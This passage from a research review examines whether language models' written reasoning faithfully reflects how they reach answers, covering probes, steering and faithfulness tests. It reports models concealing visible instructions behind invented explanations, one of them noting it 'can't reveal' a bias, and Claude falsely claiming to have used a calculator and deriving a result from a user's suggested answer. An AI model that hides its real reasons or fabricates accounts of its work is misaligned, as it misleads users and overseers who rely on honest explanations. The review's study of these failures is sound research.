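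In the two full conversations that Hao and colleagues published, the inserted text was still visible to the model. In one of them, DeepSeek-R1's new thinking text referred to the decision to exclude Einstein, included the line "I can't reveal that irrational bias", and outlined an academic-sounding excuse. The disclosure rates also suggest that the models could usually see the text. A model is unlikely to guess that it left out Einstein because of pseudo-scientific groups, yet Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reasons 70.9% of the time. So in most of the false explanations, the model failed to report something it could read.

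However, the instructions in both conversations told the model that its thinking was private and that the user could not see it without the model's permission. The models might have disclosed more without this instruction. One of the disclosing replies that Hao and colleagues quote also mentions a private thinking section, so other conversations probably included the same instruction.

The thinking text behind a false explanation does not always show that the explanation is false. In the other conversation, R1 did not mention the hatred of humans in its thinking text as it prepared its reply. It described the omission as "intentionally provocative" and began justifying it. Someone reading only this second thinking text would have found the same sort of rationalisation as in the reply.

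Where the text appears also affects the model's explanation. In a small case study with DeepSeek-R1, researchers put a similar order, to leave out Abraham Lincoln, in the user's message. When they asked about the omission, the model correctly replied that the user had told it to leave him out. When the order was in the model's instructions or its thinking text, the model invented historical criteria to explain the omission.

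### Asking for a rationale can change the choice

Asking a model to explain before choosing lets the explanation influence the choice, but the model may then make a different choice from the one that needed explaining.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, found this in a simulated survey about affordable housing. Three models played residents with given political and housing backgrounds, and said whether they would support a development near their home or farther away. Each model answered matched prompts by giving only a choice, a choice followed by a short explanation, or an explanation followed by a choice. The table gives the share of choices that differed from the choice-only answers, out of 360 comparisons per entry:

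| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column is a control. An explanation written after a choice cannot have affected it, so the differences in that column must come from chance or from the changed instructions. For Phi-4, they account for most of the apparent effect of explaining first. For Qwen and Gemma, explaining first made a large difference and made their answers less supportive of the housing on average. Phi-4's changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

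*Think Before You Lie* (2026) also found that models deciding between honesty and deception chose the honest option significantly more often when they had to reason before answering. The reasoning often resembled a balanced list of pros and cons, so a decision to deceive could surprise even someone who had read it.

Running a model again with reasoning may not explain a quick decision it made earlier. Suppose a lender's model normally outputs only "accept" or "reject", and an employee later asks it to reason about a rejected application before deciding again. The new reasoning may lead the model to reject the application again, but the original rejection happened without that reasoning and may have had a different cause.

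## Reading the answer from internal activity before the reasoning is written

Editing a model's written reasoning can change how the model uses it, so researchers can instead examine the model's internal activity as it reads the question. If they can predict its answer from this activity before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning may be an argument for a conclusion the model had already reached.

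### Probes and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Nobody assigns them meanings in advance, but a simple calculation can sometimes extract information from them.

A probe is a simple classifier that does this. To build one for yes-or-no questions, researchers choose one token and one layer, record the activity x there for hundreds of questions, and note which answer the model eventually gives to each. They then average the activity for the questions that ended in "yes", do the same for those that ended in "no", and subtract:

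w = μ_yes − μ_no

This difference of means, w, is a direction that points from the typical "no" activity towards the typical "yes" activity. The probe scores a new question by the cosine of the angle between its activity and w:

score = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, which average (3, 1) before a "yes" and (1, 3) before a "no". Then w is (2, −2). A question with activity (4, 2) scores 0.32, which suggests "yes", and a question with activity (1, 2) scores −0.32, which suggests "no".

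A common measure of a probe's quality is its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

A probe may find information that the rest of the model never uses. Steering tests whether the direction can affect the output, by adding a multiple of it to the activity while the model runs:

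x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards "no". In the example, adding w once to (1, 2) gives (3, 0), which scores 0.71. If the model now answers "yes", the direction can influence the answer.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes predicting whether a model will be right from finding when its own answer becomes stable. A probe used to study rationalisation needs to predict the model's own answer rather than whether that answer is correct, because a model can argue for a wrong answer it has already settled on.

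### Yes-or-no questions in five small models

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five instruction-tuned models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of question:

- **Anachronisms:** does a sentence about a historical event contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- **Social judgements:** is an action acceptable?
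- **Sports:** is a sentence about an athlete plausible?
- **Logical deduction:** does a statement follow from clues about the order of some objects?

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probes used the activity at that final colon. Cox and colleagues built the probes from 500 questions per task and tested them on another 500. They randomly varied whether option A or option B meant "yes", so that a probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

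The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models, with their average accuracy:

| Task | AUC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78% | 80% |
| Social judgements | 0.993–0.998 | 86% | 86% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 69% | 78% |

The probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social judgements, where reasoning hardly improved accuracy. They did much worse on logical deduction, where reasoning helped. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out their deductions largely while writing the reasoning.

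The pattern is less consistent than this comparison suggests. Reasoning helped about as much on sports as on deduction, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. On deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, rising from 65% to 90%, and also had the highest AUC. So reasoning can help even when a probe can predict much of the outcome in advance.

### A first guess or a settled answer?

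A model's early activity may contain a first guess that the reasoning then checks. Similarly, a loan officer may suspect from the first page that an application will fail, then check the figures and usually turn out to be right. Anyone who knew the officer's first impressions could predict most of the decisions, even though the officer based them on the figures.

Cox and colleagues' other tests show that an answer can be predictable before the reasoning is written without being settled. They took answers the models had got right and replaced the reasoning with dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its sports answers, even though the probe had predicted its final answers on that task well from its activity before the reasoning, with an AUC of 0.956.

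In another test, replacing the reasoning with a slightly altered version that pointed to the opposite answer changed between 52% and 78% of each model's answers on anachronisms, despite the near-perfect probes. The models could usually answer these questions without reasoning, but they often changed their answer when the altered reasoning contradicted it.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that reasoning played a more limited role in a forecasting model. When the researchers made the model answer immediately, its answer matched its usual reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. For about two-thirds of questions, reasoning mainly made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured. The reasoning may therefore help explain the model's confidence, even where it doesn't explain the choice.

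A model's internal activity can point to a specific answer before the model writes its reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) uses methods that translate this activity directly into words. For one question with the answer "Canberra", the methods ranked that word first at the question mark, from layer 25 of the model's 34. The model had not yet written "Australia", an intermediate step in its reasoning. That written step could still be accurate, because the model may have identified Australia internally on the way to Canberra.

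### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether their directions could influence the answer by steering the models away from answers the models had got right. They compared the results with steering in random directions of the same length as w and at right angles to it. They needed this baseline because any large enough disturbance can ruin a model's reasoning, and a model that picks at random between two options will change its answer about half the time. Random steering levelled off at around 50% of answers changed. Steering along w changed more, and the advantage was especially large in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which were less affected by random disturbances.

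When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often failed in one of two ways. In confabulation, the model invented a premise that supported the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. For example, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

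Many responses were incoherent. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning, and Cox and colleagues later had it reclassify a random sample of 200 responses. In that sample, GPT-5-mini had originally labelled 47 responses as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments, and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. It had labelled the other five as sound, which must be an error, since all the answers were wrong. Incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger.

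Cox and colleagues argue that the confabulations show more than a general breakdown, because a model has to choose a suitable false premise to make the wrong answer look right. They also take the non-entailments as evidence that an answer can change without the written reasoning changing to support it. But they steered every token after the prompt, including the tokens that state the answer. The steering could therefore have changed the answer directly at the end, without altering any conclusion the model had reached before it began to write. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer as a further test.

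Steering can also create the behaviour researchers are looking for. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants only after comparing their debt with their income in writing. If a researcher steers it towards "reject" at every token, it may invent a debt to justify the rejection. This would show that the model can rationalise a conclusion forced on it from outside, but not that its ordinary rejections are rationalisations.

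The direction's meaning is also uncertain. Cox and colleagues think their probes probably detect general ideas such as "impossible", which determine the answer in context, rather than a stored answer of "no". *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a direction can change a behaviour without being specific to it. Steering might alter how a model judges facts in general, and the new answer could then genuinely follow from those judgements.

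Results were much weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it was considerably lower than in the other models. Steering had a negligible effect compared with the random baseline, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write because reinforcement learning has trained them to use it. However, failed steering is hard to interpret. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that information can be readable from a model's activity even when adding a fixed direction fails to correct its errors.

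### Choosing whether to use a tool

Other reasoning models respond to steering more readily. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B as the models decided whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The researchers did not steer GPT-OSS-20B because its architecture, which divides work among specialised components, requires a different technique. This may partly explain why Cox and colleagues had so little success steering it.

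Before either model had written any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 on both sets of test questions. Their predictions got worse shortly after the reasoning began, then recovered to nearly perfect by the end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched their predictions at the end more than 80% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the outcome was predictable, but some of that predictability may have come from the request itself. For instance, if none of the available tools suits the request, the model should not call one, and a probe could do well by detecting the mismatch. The dip early in the reasoning is also consistent with the model reconsidering its first inclination before returning to it.

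The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and which way it pushed. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction that distinguished true from false statements in an unrelated task. This changed no decisions, so the tool direction did not work merely by disturbing the model.

In one case, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool was for setting the volume. Normally the model explained that it could not play the song. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned that the user might want the volume function, then set the volume to 100.

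Two language models judged how the steered reasoning differed from the original. On one question set, they agreed on a category for 58 of the cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the main change was the addition of invented facts, settings or user wishes. Steering against a tool usually led to longer hesitation in the reasoning, sometimes over a trivial detail. After a request for a salon in Pleasanton, for example, the reasoning dwelt on the missing state, and the model asked for more information instead of searching.

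Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. At the greatest steering strength, pushing it towards a tool changed 62% of decisions on one question set with reasoning, but 29% without. This gap suggests that the reasoning helped produce the decision, rather than only justifying one already made. The push probably worked partly through the text, as each reason the model invented to rationalise the push gave it more grounds for calling the tool.

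*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 workshop paper on multiple-choice questions, found signs that models from three families settle on an answer before writing their reasoning. The models' activity at the end of each answer option indicated whether they treated that option as correct. Steering this activity made a model invent reasoning for the chosen option. The effect was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

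### Easy recall and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer throughout the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At regular points, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- A probe predicted it from internal activity up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, as in a truncation test.
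- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

Ordinary probes on a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that learns which earlier tokens to draw on.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the immediate answers were highly accurate from the start, while the text did not reveal the answer until later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the text reader changed as the reasoning continued. A value near zero means that the two improved at about the same rate:

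| Model | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is strong for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 generally reached their MMLU answers later, so whether a question is easy depends on the model.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one response about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the beginning, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

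The word "performative" may suggest more pretence than the evidence supports. Gemini had instructions to report an answer only once the text gave enough evidence for one, so the method counts any delay in stating an answer as performative, even if the model is honestly checking alternatives. Training rewards a model mainly for the right final answer, so the model gains little by stating it early.

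Some apparent changes of mind were probably real. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared at 4.5% of steps in ordinary MMLU responses, but at 2.0% when the probe had been at least 90% confident throughout. In one response, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer for Python 2, then identified the question as being about Python 3. The text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. But across many responses, the researchers found no consistent relationship between the timing of such remarks and shifts in the probe's prediction.

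In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only problems that the model could not answer correctly without reasoning. The probability of the final answer typically jumped after a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and then remained high. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. The timing varied more between model families than between easy and hard problems.

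Models often kept checking and expressing doubt after the boundary, with little effect on the answer. When Scalena and colleagues changed a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's later reasoning, 95% of its answers stayed the same. When they kept only the reasoning up to the boundary and changed a fifth of its numbers, 61% stayed the same. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model could still read the intact early reasoning when they altered the later part.

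Before the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes favoured an answer other than its final one, with an average probability of 0.69. Stopping the model at that point would have given a confident answer that it later dropped. Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish these temporary answers from final ones, which is closer to what a study of rationalisation needs than predicting the answer alone.

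### Arithmetic worked out in writing

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models compute some answers only as they write. The researchers gave models small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", where the model's reasoning first works out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. They tried to read each variable's value, which was always a single digit, using a separate probe for each token, layer and variable.

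In nine models, the best probes identified the value of A correctly only 18–26% of the time before the reasoning started. During the reasoning, their accuracy rose to at least 93%, usually shortly before the value appeared in the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found much the same on school mathematics problems without using probes. Two Qwen models could give the right answer after the first written step on less than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

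Kudo and colleagues then replaced parts of Qwen2.5-7B's activity with activity from another problem. Replacing activity from the reasoning often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing activity from the question had a limited effect. Before the reasoning began, a probe could read the value of B about half the time, but replacing this activity hardly affected the value the model later wrote. The model seems to have calculated B again without using the partial information it already had.

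However, Kudo and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed during these replacements, so changing the model's internal activity on the question could not affect the answer by changing the text. They also showed each model examples of the exact steps to write. The experiment is good evidence that the written steps produced the answer, but it doesn't test whether something in the question determined which steps the model would write. They acknowledge that their study doesn't cover this.

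They see no real conflict with the results of Cox and colleagues, whose models could answer many questions from general knowledge. Cox and colleagues' probes also performed poorly on logical deduction, where the models had to combine several clues. The difference between the studies seems to depend mainly on whether a model can reach the answer without intermediate steps.

### Tracing how the model reached its answer

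Predicting a model's answer early does not show how the model reached it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from millions of features, units that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They mapped how these features influenced one another, then checked the results by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

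To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude internally identified Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". A weaker, direct link also connected Dallas to Austin. An explanation given after the answer, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", would still have described the main steps correctly.

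Claude gave a wrong explanation of how it added 36 and 59. It had used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the total, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens.

The explanation is partly right, since Claude did use the last digits. But Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of the carrying step, and the explanation left out the estimate. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process.

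The researchers also compared calculations in Claude's chain of thought. To find the square root of 0.64, Claude actually calculated the square root of 64. It could not calculate the cosine of 23,423, but in one response it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers saw no evidence that it had calculated anything.

In another prompt, Claude had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4. Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (The true value, in radians, is about 0.755.) Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's reasoning changed to reach those instead, but its calculation of the square root did not change in this way.

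This is more direct evidence of rationalisation than an early answer alone, because it shows Claude deriving a reasoning step from the conclusion that step was supposed to support. Such reasoning may also be detectable before it is written. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin report using activity from before the model wrote anything to identify reasoning influenced by a hint. Their method did as well as or better than monitors that read the whole chain of thought.

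Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The method also does not explain why a model attends to one part of the text rather than another. They could trace how Claude used the suggested 4 to produce 0.8, but could not explain why it relied on the user's answer.

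## Do the tests of faithfulness measure faithfulness?

If we know a loan classifier's rule, we can easily check whether the explanation "debt too high" is faithful to it. Nobody knows the rule behind a language model's ordinary answers, so researchers measure something they can observe, such as whether the answer changes when they delete a reasoning step, and treat the result as a sign of faithfulness. Most of the work on whether it is a good sign is recent.

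### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the usual tests measure whether a model's behaviour is self-consistent, not whether its explanations are faithful to its inner workings. This is because the tests compare outputs with one another, such as the answers before and after an edit.

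A test that uses only a model's final answers and explanations cannot always distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Suppose that the Clock network and the Pizza network, which both learned clock arithmetic, each came with the explanation "I added the two angles". The test would have to give both networks the same result, but the explanation would be faithful only to the Clock network.

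The objection matters less when an explanation names a factor, such as debt, instead of a step, because changing the factor tests the claim directly. If the decision stays the same with no debt at all, that inconsistency is evidence against the explanation, whatever happens inside the model.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and added their own measure, CC-SHAP. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. They describe it as a finer measure of self-consistency that is closer to the model's internals, which seems right. But CC-SHAP could still be high when the explanation is false. A model might reject an applicant because their postcode is on a list, then explain that the address is too far from a branch. The address contributes to both the decision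 and the explanation, so the two sets of scores could be similar.

To answer the objection, we need cases where we know the model's reasons independently of the test, so that we can check the test's results against them.

### Building cases with known reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built such cases by editing the facts stored in a model. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edited one version of the model to include the false claim that she is a researcher, and another to include the false claim that she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

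A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often it does:

diagnosticity = (pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher + half of all ties) ÷ all pairs

A test that scores explanations at random gets 0.5. These are the results for tests of reasoning written before the answer, with Qwen 2.5 7B first and Gemma 2 9B second:

| Test | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
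|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with filler | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrase | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

Replacing the reasoning with filler worked best and was the only test that beat chance for both models on every task. Several of the other tests performed at or below chance.

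For the tests that edit the reasoning, these scores use the change in the answer's probability. Lanham and colleagues originally recorded only whether the answer changed. When Zaman and Srivastava used that yes-or-no measure on Qwen, diagnosticity was between 0.444 and 0.571 in every case. Ties probably explain much of this, since removing a sentence seldom changes an easy answer, whether or not the sentence is faithful. A yes-or-no test may still show a difference between large groups of explanations, but it is little help in judging any single one.

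The known cases are less certain than they look. Zaman and Srivastava's main editing method puts the false fact in the prompt, and a model may ignore it. As a check, they measured whether the edited model found the faithful explanation more predictable than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on a fourth task, about analogies between capital cities. (The table omits that task because its labels may be wrong.)

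When the fact is in the prompt, the unfaithful explanation also contradicts something the model has just read. A test could score well by detecting this contradiction, which an ordinary rationalisation may not contain. Changing the model's parameters instead avoids the problem, and Zaman and Srivastava got mostly similar results on the tasks where they tried it. But the parameter edits often failed for fact-checking, so the best results in the table, which are for that task, have not been confirmed this way.

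Zaman and Srivastava supply the explanations themselves, so their method does not work for hint experiments, which require the model to write a new explanation after the question changes.

### Asking people to label real explanations

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, instead had people label reasoning that models had written. They collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. After this, more than 300 chains were labelled unfaithful.

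Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Shen and colleagues accept that the true process is unobservable, but argue that unfaithful reasoning tends to leave traces in the text, and list eight of them. The most common were skipped steps (24% of cases) and arguing at length for the chosen answer while neglecting the alternatives (20%).

Each of these signs can have a cause other than unfaithfulness. A model may leave out a written step because it carried out that step internally, and its written conclusion may change abruptly because the answer it was computing changed. In one published example, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, so it did not stand for any phrase, and chose the correct answer. The annotators marked this as unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning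 without explanation, but it is hard to find any reasoning that it overturned.

The annotators' final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that two people can apply the criteria consistently, especially after discussion, but not that the criteria identify reasoning that misdescribes the model's process.

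Shen and colleagues then compared eleven automatic methods with the human labels, and language models acting as judges generally came closest. This result is only partly reassuring, because the benchmark's prompt for a model judge describes the same two broad kinds of unfaithfulness that the annotators had to look for. A judge can therefore agree with the annotators by noticing the same features of the text.

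### Tests that fail where models are wrong

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed these labels and found that the labels depend heavily on whether the answer was right. In the version of the data they used, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers, so a detector that calls every wrong answer unfaithful does fairly well.

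The table gives each method's AUC for picking out unfaithful chains, where 0.5 is chance. It covers 633 chains from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every wrong answer unfaithful | 0.696 | – | – |
| Count steps that the earlier text does not support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Remove steps one at a time | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
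| Ask GPT-4o-mini to judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

None of the formula-based tests did detectably better than chance on wrong answers, although the samples were small enough to hide a modest effect. Only the model judge could still distinguish honest errors from unfaithful ones to some extent.

The result for removing steps is the strangest, since 0.349 is well below chance. The test averages how much the probability of the final answer moves when each step is missing:

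score = (1/T) Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except i)|

T is the number of steps. If removing three steps in turn moves the probability by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 0.3. Among correct answers, chains that people had labelled unfaithful averaged 0.405 and chains they had labelled faithful averaged 0.230, although a higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem works out the deleted step again, so its answer barely changes, while a model that has written an argument for an answer it could not otherwise reach depends on every line. If so, the test measures how much the answer depends on the text. They found the same reversal, without relying on the human labels, in reasoning that followed a hint without mentioning it. However, the ordinary reasoning in that comparison came only from problems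 the model had solved without a hint, so deleting steps was bound to have little effect on its answers.

When a test and a set of labels disagree this much, at least one of them, and possibly both, is a poor guide to faithfulness. One reason to doubt the labels is that the annotators may have known which answers were wrong and become more suspicious of those. Another is that the labels changed considerably between versions of the data. By Shen and colleagues' counts, only 52% of the chains labelled unfaithful had wrong answers, and the number labelled unfaithful despite correct answers later fell from 185 to 107.

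Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, used a different measure of unfaithfulness and found only a weak or inconsistent link between it and wrong answers. For each step in the reasoning, they compared the earlier steps it logically needs with the earlier steps the model's predictions depend on. If step 4 follows from steps 1 and 2, but the model's probability of writing it depends heavily on step 3, the dependence on step 3 counts as unfaithful. So whether unfaithful reasoning is concentrated in wrong answers may depend on how unfaithfulness is defined.

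Angdembay and colleagues also tried to produce known cases easily by telling a model the correct answer and asking for a convincing derivation. Probes could distinguish this reasoning from ordinary solutions in all seven models, but they were useless on the human-labelled chains. Probes trained on unmentioned hints transferred slightly better, with an average AUC of 0.616 on Llama's wrong answers. Reasoning produced on request may therefore be a poor substitute for the rationalisation that people want to detect.

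### Do gains on one test carry over to another?

If several tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three small models and two sets of questions. They had a model write several chains of thought per question, scored them with one test, trained the model towards the highest-scoring chains, and then applied the other tests.

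The experiments used the same four edits to the reasoning as Lanham and colleagues. Training on one edit raised the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Chance alone would produce a rise in about 36, so the tests have something in common, but not much. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model does well on the inserted-mistakes test if its answer changes and on the paraphrase test if its answer stays the same.

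Sun and colleagues also used a test that changes the model's parameters. They trained the model to forget the information in one reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. Training models to do well on this test helped more widely, raising scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 cases. This test is also limited, because it can only remove information that the reasoning mentions.

Even gains across many tests would not prove that the reasoning had become more faithful. Sun and colleagues found that the shared gains came mostly from reasoning that agreed better with the answer. In one example, a model chose a spa trip as good for health but wrote that spas are mainly about beauty treatments and stress relief. After training, it wrote that rest is good for health. The new reasoning supports the answer better, but the model may have chosen the spa for the same unstated reason both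 times. Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the tests is valid, because there is no agreed standard to check them against.

They left out hint tests because the results depend so much on how researchers decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how large this effect is for the twelve open models. Their overall disclosure rate was 69.7% according to Claude Sonnet 4, the stricter judge, 82.6% according to keywords and a panel of models, and 74.4% according to keywords alone.

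The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve by keywords and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh by the stricter judge, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third under the stricter judge. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the keywords and panel counted 883 cases as disclosure that the judge rejected, while the judge counted two that they rejected. Young had checked the keywords against answers given without hints, which limits accidental matches but can't establish whether merely mentioning the professor counts as disclosure.

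No human labels exist for these cases, and the dispute over omitted hints suggests that people would disagree about them too. A disclosure rate means little without the judge's instructions, and when two studies use different judges, a difference in their rates may be due only to the judges.

### Can the explanation predict the model?

A simulatability test measures whether someone who has read the explanation can predict the model's output better than someone who hasn't. It doesn't examine what happens inside the model. Because explanations often reveal the answer they accompany, researchers prefer to test predictions on a different input.

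Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passages. A model answered the first question and an explanation accompanied its answer. GPT-5-mini then had to predict how the model would answer the second question, with and without seeing the explanation. Some explanations were the model's own. Others turned feature attributions into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each type added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

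| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Model's explanation after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word or short phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The model's reasoning helped the predictor most, and its later explanation helped much less. This difference does not by itself show that the reasoning was more faithful, because Hong and Roth found that one model's reasoning also helped the predictor predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about the other models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Since the other models never saw Llama's reasoning, most of its value must come from the information it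 gives about the passage and the questions, and only a smaller part from anything specific to Llama.

In one example, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning shown to the predictor already states that the passage does not mention this office. The predictor correctly concluded that the model would decline to answer, but this required little knowledge of how the model works.

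An explanation can also help people predict decisions because its stated reason happens to correlate with the real one. Suppose a lender uses classifier B, which looks only at postcodes, and nearly everyone with heavy debts lives in a listed postcode while nearly everyone else lives elsewhere. Someone who believes the explanation "debt too high" will predict most decisions correctly. Their predictions will fail only for unusual applicants, such as someone without debt who lives in a listed postcode, and a test that samples ordinary applicants may include very few of them.

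A faithful explanation can also correctly identify a word that influenced one answer without helping an observer predict the next. Hong and Roth therefore treat simulatability as a measure of usefulness, separate from faithfulness. Simulatability comes closest to testing faithfulness when the new inputs separate the stated reason from other likely causes, as changing only the applicant's debt does.

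### What each test can get wrong

In the table below, a false positive is a faithful explanation that a test marks as unfaithful, and a false negative is an unfaithful explanation that passes. Some errors can be avoided with a control, such as repeating a citation test without the planted words.

| Test | What researchers change | What they observe | Possible false positive | Possible false negative | Access needed |
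|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature deletion | Input features with high scores | Whether the output changes | Other features carry the same information | The altered input is so odd that it disrupts the model | Repeated queries |
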